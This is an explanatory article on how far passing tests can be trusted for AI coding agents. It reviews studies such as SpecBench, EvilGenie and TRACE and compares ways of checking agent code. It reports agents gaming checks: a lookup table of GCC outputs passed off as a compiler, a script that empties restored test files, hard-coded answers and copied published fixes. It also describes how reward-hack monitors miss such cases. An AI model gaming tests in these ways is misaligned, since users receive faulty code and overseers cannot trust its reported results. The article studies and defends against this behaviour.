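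His data also show that some tasks are much harder for a model than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems on an average of 27% of its attempts, but ten attempts at each would solve only 61% of the problems, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. The small Qwen model's gains from extra attempts at SWE-bench tasks levelled off in the same way. Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of switching between them. Splitting the attempts between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B added 1.6 points, but would have added five if their failures had been independent.

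Iyengar tested a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to score its patches before submission. When the agent had only one attempt, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct patches and the agent couldn't try again. His method therefore used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This fits the argument that later passes need closer checking. The advice to use no filter on a single attempt depends on treating a wrong patch as no worse than no patch.

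### False passes by a real coding agent

HumanEval problems are tiny, so the pattern also needs checking in real projects. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B make eight attempts at each of 512 bug-fixing tasks, with the tests hidden. The attempts produced 1,854 different patches that passed. Of these, 26.1% were false passes by a cautious definition, which required Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both to judge the patch wrong and a script to show that it broke something that worked before. For another 37.3%, the two models did not agree that the patch was correct, but there was no such proof that it was wrong.

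False passes were common on both easy and hard tasks. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many of the eight attempts passed, the share of wrong patches was between 19% and 36% in every group, compared with 2% on easy tasks and 67% on hard ones in the invented example. The difference in reliability between early and late passes would therefore be smaller for this agent than in the example, and may not exist at all. Even its early passes would need checking.

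The comparison isn't exact. The researchers left out tasks the model always solved. They also grouped tasks by the number of passes, including false ones, so a hard task with weak tests could look easy. Their definition of a false pass misses fixes that are merely incomplete. But when two of the researchers checked 15 of the confirmed false passes by hand, one judged only 10 of them wrong and the other only 12.

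Repeated failure can also mean that a task's test is faulty. The study found that, among tasks in the original collection, 74% of those the model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. On a task with such a test, *p* is close to zero however good the agent is. In one task, from the Python library Moto, the test required a feature that the bug report never mentioned. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the report asked and failed, and the only one that passed had gone beyond the request. On a task like this, a loop that retries until something passes would reject good patches and keep the one that happened to match the test.

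### When attempts aren't independent

The derivation assumes that each attempt starts afresh, but most coding agents see why the previous attempt failed. This feedback can raise *p*, since a test failure for the year 1900, for example, points directly to the missing century rule. But the agent also learns that 1900 is one of the years tested, which makes it easier to write code that is right for that year and wrong for others. Feedback can therefore raise *q* too, whether the agent special-cases the input on purpose or makes a narrow repair in good faith.

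The reliability of a pass depends on whether *p* or *q* rises by the larger factor. If feedback doubles both, the agent finishes sooner and its passes are as reliable as before. Suppose instead that, after a few failures, *p* rises from 20% to 30% and *q* from 5% to 15%. The agent is now more likely to solve the task on its next attempt, but a third of its passes are wrong instead of a fifth.

Attempts can also be too similar. Iyengar notes that his formula ignores duplicate and near-duplicate solutions within a task. An agent gains nothing by resubmitting the same failed patch, so ten attempts with repeats may amount to only three or four.

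*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) compares fresh attempts with attempts that use feedback. Two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, each answered 72 short programming tasks. If an answer failed the visible checks, the model tried once from scratch and, separately, once with its rejected answer and the error message. On held-out tests, Ornith solved 37 tasks on its first try, 43 with a fresh second attempt and 38 with feedback. Gemma solved 40, 45 and 46 respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant.

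The visible checks were weak, and for 16 of the 40 Python tasks they didn't test the function's output at all. They accepted 69 of Ornith's answers, of which 25 were wrong, and 62 of Gemma's, of which 11 were wrong. Going by Rykhtik's totals, 17 of Ornith's 54 accepted first answers were wrong, compared with 8 of its 15 accepted retries. For Gemma, 9 of 49 accepted first answers and 2 of 13 accepted retries were wrong. Ornith's results fit the prediction that later passes are less reliable and Gemma's don't, but there were only 28 accepted retries, and the totals don't show which of the wrong ones were fresh attempts and which used feedback.

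## Whether longer search closes the gap between visible and held-out tests

A large program can pass some tests and fail others, whereas a small bug fix usually passes or fails as a whole. An outer loop can therefore keep working on the same large program and raise its score step by step. If the visible tests are incomplete, the extra steps might gradually make the program correct or only fit it more closely to those tests. SpecBench (Zhao et al., May 2026) helps distinguish these outcomes because it also scores the code on held-out tests.

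### Two sets of tests for one program

Each SpecBench task asks the agent to build a complete piece of software, such as a spreadsheet engine, a Game Boy emulator or a version of Git. The reference solution for the smallest task, a JSON parser, has about 1,500 lines, and the one for the operating-system kernel has about 110,000. Zhao and colleagues count 30 tasks, though their full list has 31. The agent receives a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and a set of visible tests. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests.

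The visible tests check one feature at a time. For the SQL database, one visible test might select rows from a table and another might join two tables. The held-out tests use several features together. According to Zhao and colleagues, the specification already requires these combinations, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. The reference solution passes both sets, so it is possible to satisfy both. The reward hacking gap, Δ, is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. A small gap alone doesn't show that a program works, because a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

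The study covered Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax families. Each agent ran inside one of three loops: Huntley's loop, which returns the last version; Autoresearch, which keeps the best version so far; or AIDE's tree search, which can branch from an earlier version. At each step, the agent had up to ten minutes, or twenty on compiler tasks, to work on one version of the code. The loop then ran the visible tests and used the score to guide the next step. It also ran the held-out tests, but never showed the agent the results. Zhao and colleagues' released software has settings for 5, 10, 25 or 50 steps. The study included about 2,000 runs and cost about $39,000.

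All four researchers work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, so they have a stake in how the three loops compare. Their results don't particularly favor AIDE, though, and the worst failure they describe came from it.

### Larger programs, larger gaps

In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 points with every loop. With Codex, AIDE produced the highest held-out score and Autoresearch the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap. No loop was best for every agent, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of loop matters less than the choice of model.

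The worst gaps grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. This gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (28 in their abstract). The worst-case gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a rough guide to the gap on any one task.

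Their explanation is that a larger program has many more ways for its parts to interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, for example, and forty form 780. A suite that tests each feature separately would need four times as many tests for the larger program, but would leave about 17 times as many pairs untested.

In SpecBench, the visible suites don't even grow in step with the programs:

| Length of reference solution | Average length | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
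|---|---|---|---|
| Short (under 10,000 lines) | 5,100 lines | 53 | 96 |
| Medium | 13,800 lines | 66 | 209 |
| Long | 45,600 lines | 54 | 844 |

The long programs have about nine times as many lines per visible test as the short ones, so thinner testing may account for much of the trend. A project whose test suite has grown along with its code might therefore have a much smaller gap than its size suggests. The programming language also changes with size, with seven of the nine shortest tasks in Python and eight of the nine longest in C.

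### What further steps do to the gap

If the gap between visible and held-out tests came only from unfinished work, it should shrink as the agent continues. Zhao and colleagues calculated the gap after every step and found that it didn't reliably shrink. The typical gap, averaged over the middle half of the runs, stayed above zero throughout. For Codex and Claude Code, it started fairly small and rose later in the search. It also rose with AIDE and Huntley's loop, but stayed flatter with Autoresearch. The 90th-percentile gap remained high and often increased.

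A growing gap doesn't mean that the code is getting worse. An early version that passes 20% of the visible tests can't have a gap of more than 20 points. Suppose it passes 15% of the held-out tests, and a later version passes 100% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones. The gap has grown from 5 points to 40, but the program is far better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both scores as well as the gap. It treats a rising visible score as a sign of overoptimisation only when performance on the real task falls. SpecBench's step-by-step results give only the gap, so they show that longer search leaves one, but not how often it makes the software worse.

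The way the loops choose versions helps explain why the gap persists. A narrow fix for one failing feature raises the visible score as much as a redesign that would make all the features work together, and usually takes less work. A redesign may also break passing tests for a while, in which case Autoresearch would discard it.

### The compiler that AIDE discarded

In one run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines under AIDE, but later in the search replaced it with a worse program. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, which was installed on the machine, and saved their outputs in a table. The new "compiler" computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the source code it receives, uses it to look up the stored output, and writes a program that prints that output.

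| Version | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored answers, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The table can't compile anything, so it fails on every program that isn't in it. AIDE still selected it for its score on the visible tests, and Autoresearch would have selected it too.

This case meets the stricter definition of overoptimisation, since the held-out score fell from 43% to zero while the visible score rose. More steps would probably not have helped, because a real compiler would have had to pass more than 97% of the visible tests to replace the table, and the best one the search had found passed 53%. The case was also extreme, as AIDE's programs for this task had a median gap of 55 points, and the largest gaps, up to 99 points, came from tables like this one.

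### The database whose features didn't work together

The SQL database with a separate handler for each command, which passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, contained no such trick. Consider a query that counts the employees in each department and lists the departments with more than five:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
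GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

The JOIN handler has to match each employee with a department before the GROUP BY handler groups the combined rows by department name. But in the agent's database, GROUP BY couldn't find columns that came from a join, so a query like this one failed before HAVING could filter the groups. None of the visible tests required the handlers to share a record of the available columns.

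The task has only 15 visible tests and 11 held-out ones, so 35% is about four tests, and each held-out test changes the score by nine points. The exact size of the gap therefore means little, but the fault is easy to see in the code.

To narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues let the agent see tests that combine features. They first added some combinations to the visible suite, then added ones about as difficult as the held-out tests, which stayed the same. On the database task, this cut the gap from 35 points to 9. The 35 is presumably an average over several runs, since the program described above had a gap of 65. On the C compiler task, however, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed.

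Zhao and colleagues think extra tests help when the agent can build the combined features but has had no reason to. The compiler's parts depend on one another so closely that a change made for one test can break another, and the agent struggled to pass the larger suite. The held-out scores would be more informative than the gaps here too, because a gap can shrink when the visible tests get harder, even if the held-out score doesn't improve.

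### Anthropic's compiler on new tests

Zhao and colleagues also ran their C compiler tests on the compiler that Claude agents had written for Anthropic. It failed one of the 46 visible tests and 50 of the 299 held-out ones, for pass rates of 97.8% and 83.3%, a gap of 14.5 points.

Most of those 50 failures came from a group of 61 tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. Anthropic's compiler accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, a second declaration of the same variable, and a `break` statement outside any loop, all of which GCC rejects. Anthropic's compiler passed more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combine several features, so there was hardly any gap for valid code.

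The agents had worked with the GCC torture suite, a large collection of C programs that compiler developers use to check their work. The suite tests whether valid programs produce the right output, but not whether invalid ones cause an error. Further rounds against it would have given the agents no reason to add the missing error checks. Their absence matters little to someone compiling Linux, whose code is already valid, but much more to a programmer writing new code, who relies on the compiler to point out mistakes.

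The 14.5-point gap doesn't measure reward hacking in the usual sense, because the agents that wrote the compiler had never used SpecBench's visible tests. They had used some of the held-out tests, since 150 of the 299 come from the torture suite. If the compiler passed all 150, as Zhao and colleagues' description implies, it passed 99 of the 149 tests that were new to it, or 66%, compared with 83.3% of the full held-out set.

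Zhao and colleagues describe the compiler differently from Anthropic. They write that it has 186,000 lines, that Claude built it under continuous human supervision, and that it passes the full torture suite. Carlini gives 100,000 lines and a 99% pass rate, and writes that the agents worked without active human intervention. He planned to let Claude keep changing the code after his article appeared, which may explain the extra lines and the higher pass rate, but not the disagreement over supervision. Zhao and colleagues conclude that even careful human guidance leaves a gap, but by Carlini's account he mostly guided the agents by giving them tests.

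### An earlier study, with a longer search

In an earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the same four researchers found a gap that widened as the search went on. The agents had to improve existing code, so there was no final test to pass and the search could always continue. The search ran for 100 steps with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5.

In 43 of the tasks, from the KernelBench benchmark, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran by itself, and the researchers then measured whether using it in a complete model made training faster. Another ten tasks, from ALE-Bench, were scheduling, packing and similar problems. The agent saw its score on a limited set of test cases, and the researchers used the full set. They counted a run as reward hacking if the score the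 agent saw had improved but their own measurement hadn't.

By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with an apparent improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The researchers suggest that the agents found most of the real improvements early, and that the search then increasingly selected changes that raised only the visible score.

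Some of the changes were clearly improper, such as switching off calculations that training needs. But a run could also count as reward hacking when the agent had made a real improvement in what the visible score measured. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of the training time. Making it run 1.2 times as fast does improve the kernel, but shortens training by only about a third of 1%, which might be too small to detect. The reward hacking rates therefore include real improvements that made no practical difference, as well as tricks.

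The researchers then tried having the agent periodically review its search history, including the code changes and scores, and judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it concluded that it was, later prompts included a warning. The scoring stayed the same.

| When the agent reviewed itself | Reward hacking, KernelBench | Reward hacking, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
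| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Self-review at every new best score reduced reward hacking by 19 points on KernelBench but increased it by 21 points on ALE-Bench. Review after 15% of steps helped while review after 10% or 20% didn't, which is hard to explain, so chance may account for some of these differences. The ALE-Bench results are especially uncertain because they come from only ten problems. This evidence doesn't give developers enough reason to rely on self-review.

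The Weco researchers later built a loop that selected on hidden scores instead. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent rewrote the code of another. The rewritten agent still saw only visible scores while it worked on a task, but the outer loop accepted a rewrite only if the agent's finished solutions did better on hidden data. Over eight days, the loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. On a separate set of kernel tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the rewritten agent, compared with 39% for an agent that Weco's staff had developed by hand.

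One possible reason is that the loop rejects agents that fit their code to the visible score, because they do badly on hidden data. But the rewrites also changed how the agent searched and what it remembered, and any of those changes could have reduced the shortcuts. Separating these explanations would require a matching run that selects on visible scores. Hidden scores also become less reliable once a loop uses them to choose among a hundred versions, because the top version may have won by luck.

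### What the gap measures

Few of SpecBench's gaps came from deliberate exploits, so "reward hacking" is too strong a name for most of them. Far more came from programs whose features didn't work together or that missed unusual cases. A company that used the gap to compare two models' honesty could easily get the wrong answer.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting deliberate shortcuts on programming puzzles. A language model judge worked very well in clear cases, and held-out tests added little. As in the leap-year example, someone has to read the code to tell a shortcut from a mistake.

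A more serious objection is that the held-out tests may be harder. The reference solution shows that a program can pass both sets, but not that they are equally difficult. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly in 95% of cases, and each visible test uses one feature while each held-out test uses three. If the errors are independent, the program will pass 95% of the visible tests and about 86% of the held-out ones. An honest programmer with an ordinary error rate could therefore have a gap of about nine points.

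The experiment with extra visible tests supports this objection. On several tasks, the gap hardly changed even when the agent could see combined tests, and Zhao and colleagues infer that those combinations are hard to implement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* suggests allowing for this by subtracting the gap that existed before the agent began optimising. For SpecBench, one could have an agent write the program from the specification alone, run both sets of tests, and use the gap between the results as the baseline.

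Anthropic's compiler gives a rough idea of what such a comparison would show. The agents that wrote it hadn't worked on SpecBench's visible tests, but it still had a gap of 14.5 points, or about 31 without the tests from the torture suite. The median gap for AIDE's compilers was 55 points, so between a quarter and just over half of that gap might reflect the choice of tests. This estimate could be far off because it relies on a single compiler with faults of its own.

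The objection doesn't apply to the table of stored answers, because AIDE discarded a program that did better on the same held-out tests. Even where the objection does apply, the gap still matters to users, because a database that fails on combined queries is faulty whether the agent fitted its code to the visible tests or just found the combinations difficult.

### Stronger models and shortcuts

In SpecBench, stronger models tended to have smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Strong and weak models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. Claude Opus 4.6 is hard to fit into this pattern, because it was one of the strongest models available that spring, yet Claude Code had a gap of more than 40 points with every loop.

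Zhong and colleagues found something close to the opposite on their impossible tasks, where more capable models generally cheated more often. Both findings can be right, because a stronger model is more likely to find the honest solution that a SpecBench task has, while a model can pass an impossible task only by taking a shortcut. Some of those shortcuts take considerable skill, such as GPT-5's object that counts as equal to any string.

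An invented example shows how a model can look better on one benchmark and worse on the other:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an honest solution to an ordinary task | 30% | 80% |
| Passes with a shortcut if it finds no honest solution | 20% | 50% |
| Shortcuts on ordinary tasks | 14% | 10% |
| Shortcuts on impossible tasks | 20% | 50% |

The stronger model is more likely to take a shortcut when it is stuck, but on ordinary tasks it gets stuck less often. The example leaves out honest mistakes, which cause most of SpecBench's gaps and should also become less common as models improve.

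General ability is only part of the explanation. Zhong and colleagues found that the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, so developers can evidently make a model more capable and also less likely to cheat. The type of task matters too. In the earlier Weco study, without self-review, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of reward hacking on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%). GPT-5.1-Codex showed the reverse pattern, with 70.5% and 55.7%.

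Newer models have replaced all the main ones in these studies. If the SpecBench trend continues, their gaps should be smaller, but Zhao and colleagues haven't shown that it does. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* gives a reason for caution. Jain, who works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro. Its tasks come from real projects that have already fixed the bugs. In 63% of its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting had looked up the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell by 14.1 points. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and the loss didn't grow similarly from one version of OpenAI's models to the next.

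SpecBench's gap wouldn't reveal this kind of shortcut, because a fix copied from the project's own developers would normally pass both the visible and held-out tests.

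## How to check code that has passed its tests

A user who receives code that passes every visible test can check it further in several ways, from rerunning a clean copy of the tests to having an experienced developer read the change. The cheaper checks miss a lot, and the dearer ones make mistakes of their own. The leap-year function with a special case for 1900 makes them easy to compare:

```python
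def is_leap(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

It passes all five visible tests, but it is wrong for 2100 and for most other years that end in 00.

### Restoring the test files

The easiest check is to restore the original test files and run them. This catches the edited test for 1900 but not the special case. The harness also has to protect the test script, the settings and anything else that runs with the tests. In the Kubernetes port described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a build script that would empty the test files after the verifier restored them.

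An edited or deleted test file isn't enough reason to reject the code. In *EvilGenie*, researchers gave agents programming puzzles in a folder that also held the test cases and the test script. On five of the 145 puzzles with clear specifications, Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the script after its solution had passed. All five solutions were correct, and the researchers think the model had learned in training to tidy up after itself. Rerunning the original tests gives the right result in these cases, whereas rejecting code whenever the test files have changed would throw out working solutions.

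### Tests the agent hasn't seen

Held-out tests take more work, because someone has to write them from the specification and keep them away from the agent. A test for 2100 exposes the special case, but a test for 2000 doesn't. The function is wrong for only 74 of the years from 1 to 9999, so ten randomly chosen years would catch it about 7% of the time. Testing years where the specification changes the rule works better.

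*EvilGenie* tested Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI on 154 puzzles, holding back 30% of each puzzle's test cases, up to ten. In total, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacking, three used a rule of thumb that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest mistakes (three programs were too slow and one missed an unusual case). Each honest mistake failed only one held-out test, so the number of failures can help a reviewer guess what went wrong.

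Three of Claude Code's rules of thumb also passed the held-out tests, because the puzzles' test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. Held-out tests drawn from the same collection as the visible ones miss the same kinds of input. At least two other attempts by Claude Code to hard-code answers failed some visible tests, so a researcher who checked only passing submissions for cheating would have missed them.

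### Generated inputs and reference programs

In property-based testing, a person writes a rule that every correct program must satisfy, and a tool checks the program against it on thousands of generated inputs. Nobody has to work out the expected answer for each input, but the choice of rule matters. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so a tester might check that the program gives the same answer for any year and the one 400 years later. The special case breaks this rule only for 1500 and 1900, and the half-rule from the earlier example never breaks it. A better rule is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. The special case gives 99 or 100 and the half-rule gives 96, so both fail on the first input.

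If a trustworthy program already does the same job, the tester can compare the two directly. Python's standard library includes a leap-year function, and checking 9,999 years against it takes a fraction of a second. The table shows how the three wrong versions do:

| Check | Edited test | Special case for 1900 | Half the century rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test file | fails | passes | passes |
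| Same answer 400 years later | passes | fails for 2 years | passes |
| 97 leap years in any 400 | fails | fails | fails |
| Comparison with Python's function | 75 wrong | 74 wrong | 24 wrong |

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) used both methods on much larger programs. Agents had to revive ten pieces of scientific software that no longer ran and write thirteen industrial programs from specifications. For four business systems, the verifier checked after every document that certain rules still held, such as that the ledger must balance, and it counted a discrepancy of one cent as a failure. A ledger can balance even when a payment is posted to the wrong account, so other checks are needed too. For QuPath, a program that analyses microscope images, the researchers compared the revived version with the official release, and their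 results agreed on the 3,842 cells in a test slide.

They also combined the two methods. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a set of tools for programming industrial controllers. The verifier then generated 300 random programs and ran each one through both the agent's tools and a reference interpreter. The results matched for 298 of the programs.

New features seldom have a reference program to compare against, and when one exists, any mistake in it counts as correct. The agent must not be able to run the reference itself, because it could then store the answers, as Codex did with GCC.

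### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing checks the tests instead of the code. A tool makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing a number or removing a condition, and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the tests can't detect that fault. The tool repeats this for hundreds of mutants. If the test suite takes one minute to run, testing 500 mutants takes more than eight hours of computing time.

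Suppose the tool starts from the full calendar rule and the five visible tests. One mutant drops the exception for years divisible by 400, and another replaces "divisible by 4" with "divisible by 2". Both pass all five tests. Adding tests for 2000 and for an even year not divisible by 4, such as 2022, would catch them.

The tool is less useful on the special-cased function. If it changes 1900 to 1901 in the second line, the test for 1900 fails, so the special case looks well tested. The tool can't produce mutants of the missing century rule, because the function has no code for that rule.

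Planted faults can also show whether an agent's own tests are any good. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small web services, five times each, along with its own tests. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests. The researchers then ran the agent's tests on reference versions of the services containing 46 planted faults, all of which the visible tests missed.

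| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| The same model with an empty context | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with an empty context | 85.1% |

The separate tester wrote its first tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code. It did better than the original agent on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on 34. The original agent often failed to test details that it had implemented correctly. For example, one service used a key to stop a retried payment from going through twice, and the specification tied that key to the user. The agent's code did this, but its tests would still have passed if a later change had tied the key to the login session instead.

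The agent's own tests had caught about 95% of ordinary mutants, so a high mutation score didn't guarantee that the tests covered such details. GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence about mixing providers, because the study compared only one pair of models. The full check used about 126,000 extra tokens per program. None of the agent's programs was faulty, so the study measured how well tests catch planted faults, not how many of an agent's own mistakes a second agent would find.

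A separate tester that wrote its tests before reading the code also helped by raising at least one question about the specification in 91% of runs. On the payment service, it asked whether an empty key should count as valid, a question that the researchers had deliberately left open and that never came up in the original agent's tests.

### A model as reviewer

A model can read the change, the specification and, if the user has kept it, the trajectory. The special case for 1900 is easy to spot, because a general calendar rule should not name a specific year. The trajectory would also show that the agent added the line just after the test for 1900 failed.

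In *EvilGenie*, each judging model received the puzzle and the submitted program, but not the trajectory. Among 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, people had confirmed 12 cases of reward hacking. GPT-5 missed two of them and wrongly flagged three other submissions. It missed none on the clear puzzles. Several older judges did about as well, and 12 cases are too few to rank the best ones with confidence.

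Those figures may overstate the judges' accuracy. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed a submission only if a judge or another automatic check had flagged it, so a shortcut that all these checks missed would have counted as honest work. The programs were also easy to review, since each was a short solution to one puzzle. Zhong and colleagues' monitors did much better on puzzles than on changes to real projects.

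Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) used longer records in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 trajectories averaging 26 messages each, and 249 of the trajectories are clean. Claude Opus 4.5 invented the trajectories, including the tool results, and three engineers checked them.

GPT-5.2 was the best detector, scoring 45% when it judged each trajectory alone and 63% when it saw several together. The researchers describe the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but by their own definition it is a macro F1 score. An F1 score combines the share of a detector's alarms that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and the macro version averages the scores for hacked and clean trajectories. Labelling each of the 517 trajectories by coin toss would score about 50%, so GPT-5.2 did worse than chance when it judged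 them one at a time.

Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations when it judged trajectories one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. It gained 34 points when it could compare trajectories. The judges were best at spotting tampered tests and code aimed at particular test cases, and much worse at spotting leaked information or misused tools. They often cleared a trajectory if the user in it had accepted the work or the agent had openly described what it did. An honest admission in the agent's final message could therefore make a judge less suspicious, when it should make the judge more suspicious.

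The three best models agreed on 91% of their verdicts, so a second model will probably miss many of the cases that the first one misses.

Current models should do better than the detectors in TRACE, which date from January 2026 or earlier. But when researchers in Zhang and colleagues' November study checked a sample by hand, they disagreed with several verdicts that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had both given.

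### What maintainers reject

Human review is usually the most expensive check, but a person who knows a project can notice problems that nobody thought to test. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

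All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had faulty or missing documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and two had other quality problems. One had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on an average task.

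In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers would have merged only about half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% approval as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

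The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed: the patch didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or the code quality was poor. Only the first two clearly describe false passes, so the results don't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. Among patches that fell short, more of Claude Opus 4's than of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models.

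Unlike human contributors, the agents had only one try at each patch and couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments. METR thinks better prompts might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. Still, a user who merged every passing patch without reading it would have accepted many that these maintainers wouldn't.

### Asking the agent to extend its own code

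Some faults cause trouble only when someone has to change the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests for such faults with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. An agent writes a first version, then has to extend its own code to meet a new specification at each later stage. It starts each stage with an empty context and never sees the tests. In one problem, it builds a search tool for Python files and later has to support JavaScript, C++, Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote its first version around Python has to redo much of the work.

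No agent completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. These included the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake could spoil every later result. When the researchers counted only the new tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages. Averaged over the agents, the share of stages at which the code passed the tests of its main functions fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem, while the cost per stage more than doubled. (Later stages may also be harder.)

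Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. They call this share structural erosion. Each function gets a weight:

```
weight = C × √L
```

Here *C* is the function's cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through it, which rises with each decision, and *L* is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with *C* above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 160 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

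Erosion increased in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code increased in 75.5%. The agents' code was about twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, which also worsened less often over time. Prompts that asked for good code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline. They also raised costs by an average of 12.1% per stage and slightly reduced the number of correct results.

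A user could try this check by asking a fresh agent for a small extension. For the leap-year function, the extension might count the leap years between two dates. The new code could be correct and still give a wrong count for any period that includes 2100, and anyone who traced the error would find the line that special-cases 1900. The check takes another agent run, and it can miss a fault that the extension doesn't trigger.

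### When the checker is wrong

A checker can reject good code as well as accept bad code. Sion and April counted 323 tests written by their separate testers as invalid because the tests failed on the reference program. They later found that 282 of these had failed because their own harness called the tests without the required arguments, which made every program fail.

The fault also affected decisions about whether to release the code. With the most thorough set of tests, the system blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. When the researchers ran the same tests properly, it still did so in eight runs, because one wrong test was enough to stop a release. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the separate testers' tests were wrong, mostly because they required something the specification left open. After Sion and April removed every test that failed on the reference program, the system blocked a correct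 program in two runs.

During one run, the agent noticed that the failures came from missing arguments and left its code alone. An agent told to keep working until everything passed might have changed the code instead. *EvilGenie* included nine puzzles whose tests rejected some valid answers, and Codex hard-coded answers on four of them but on only one of the other 145.

Liu and colleagues kept a log of the defects they found in their own verifiers. It lists 28, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. (These are counts of known defects, so they don't show how often the verifiers gave a wrong answer.)

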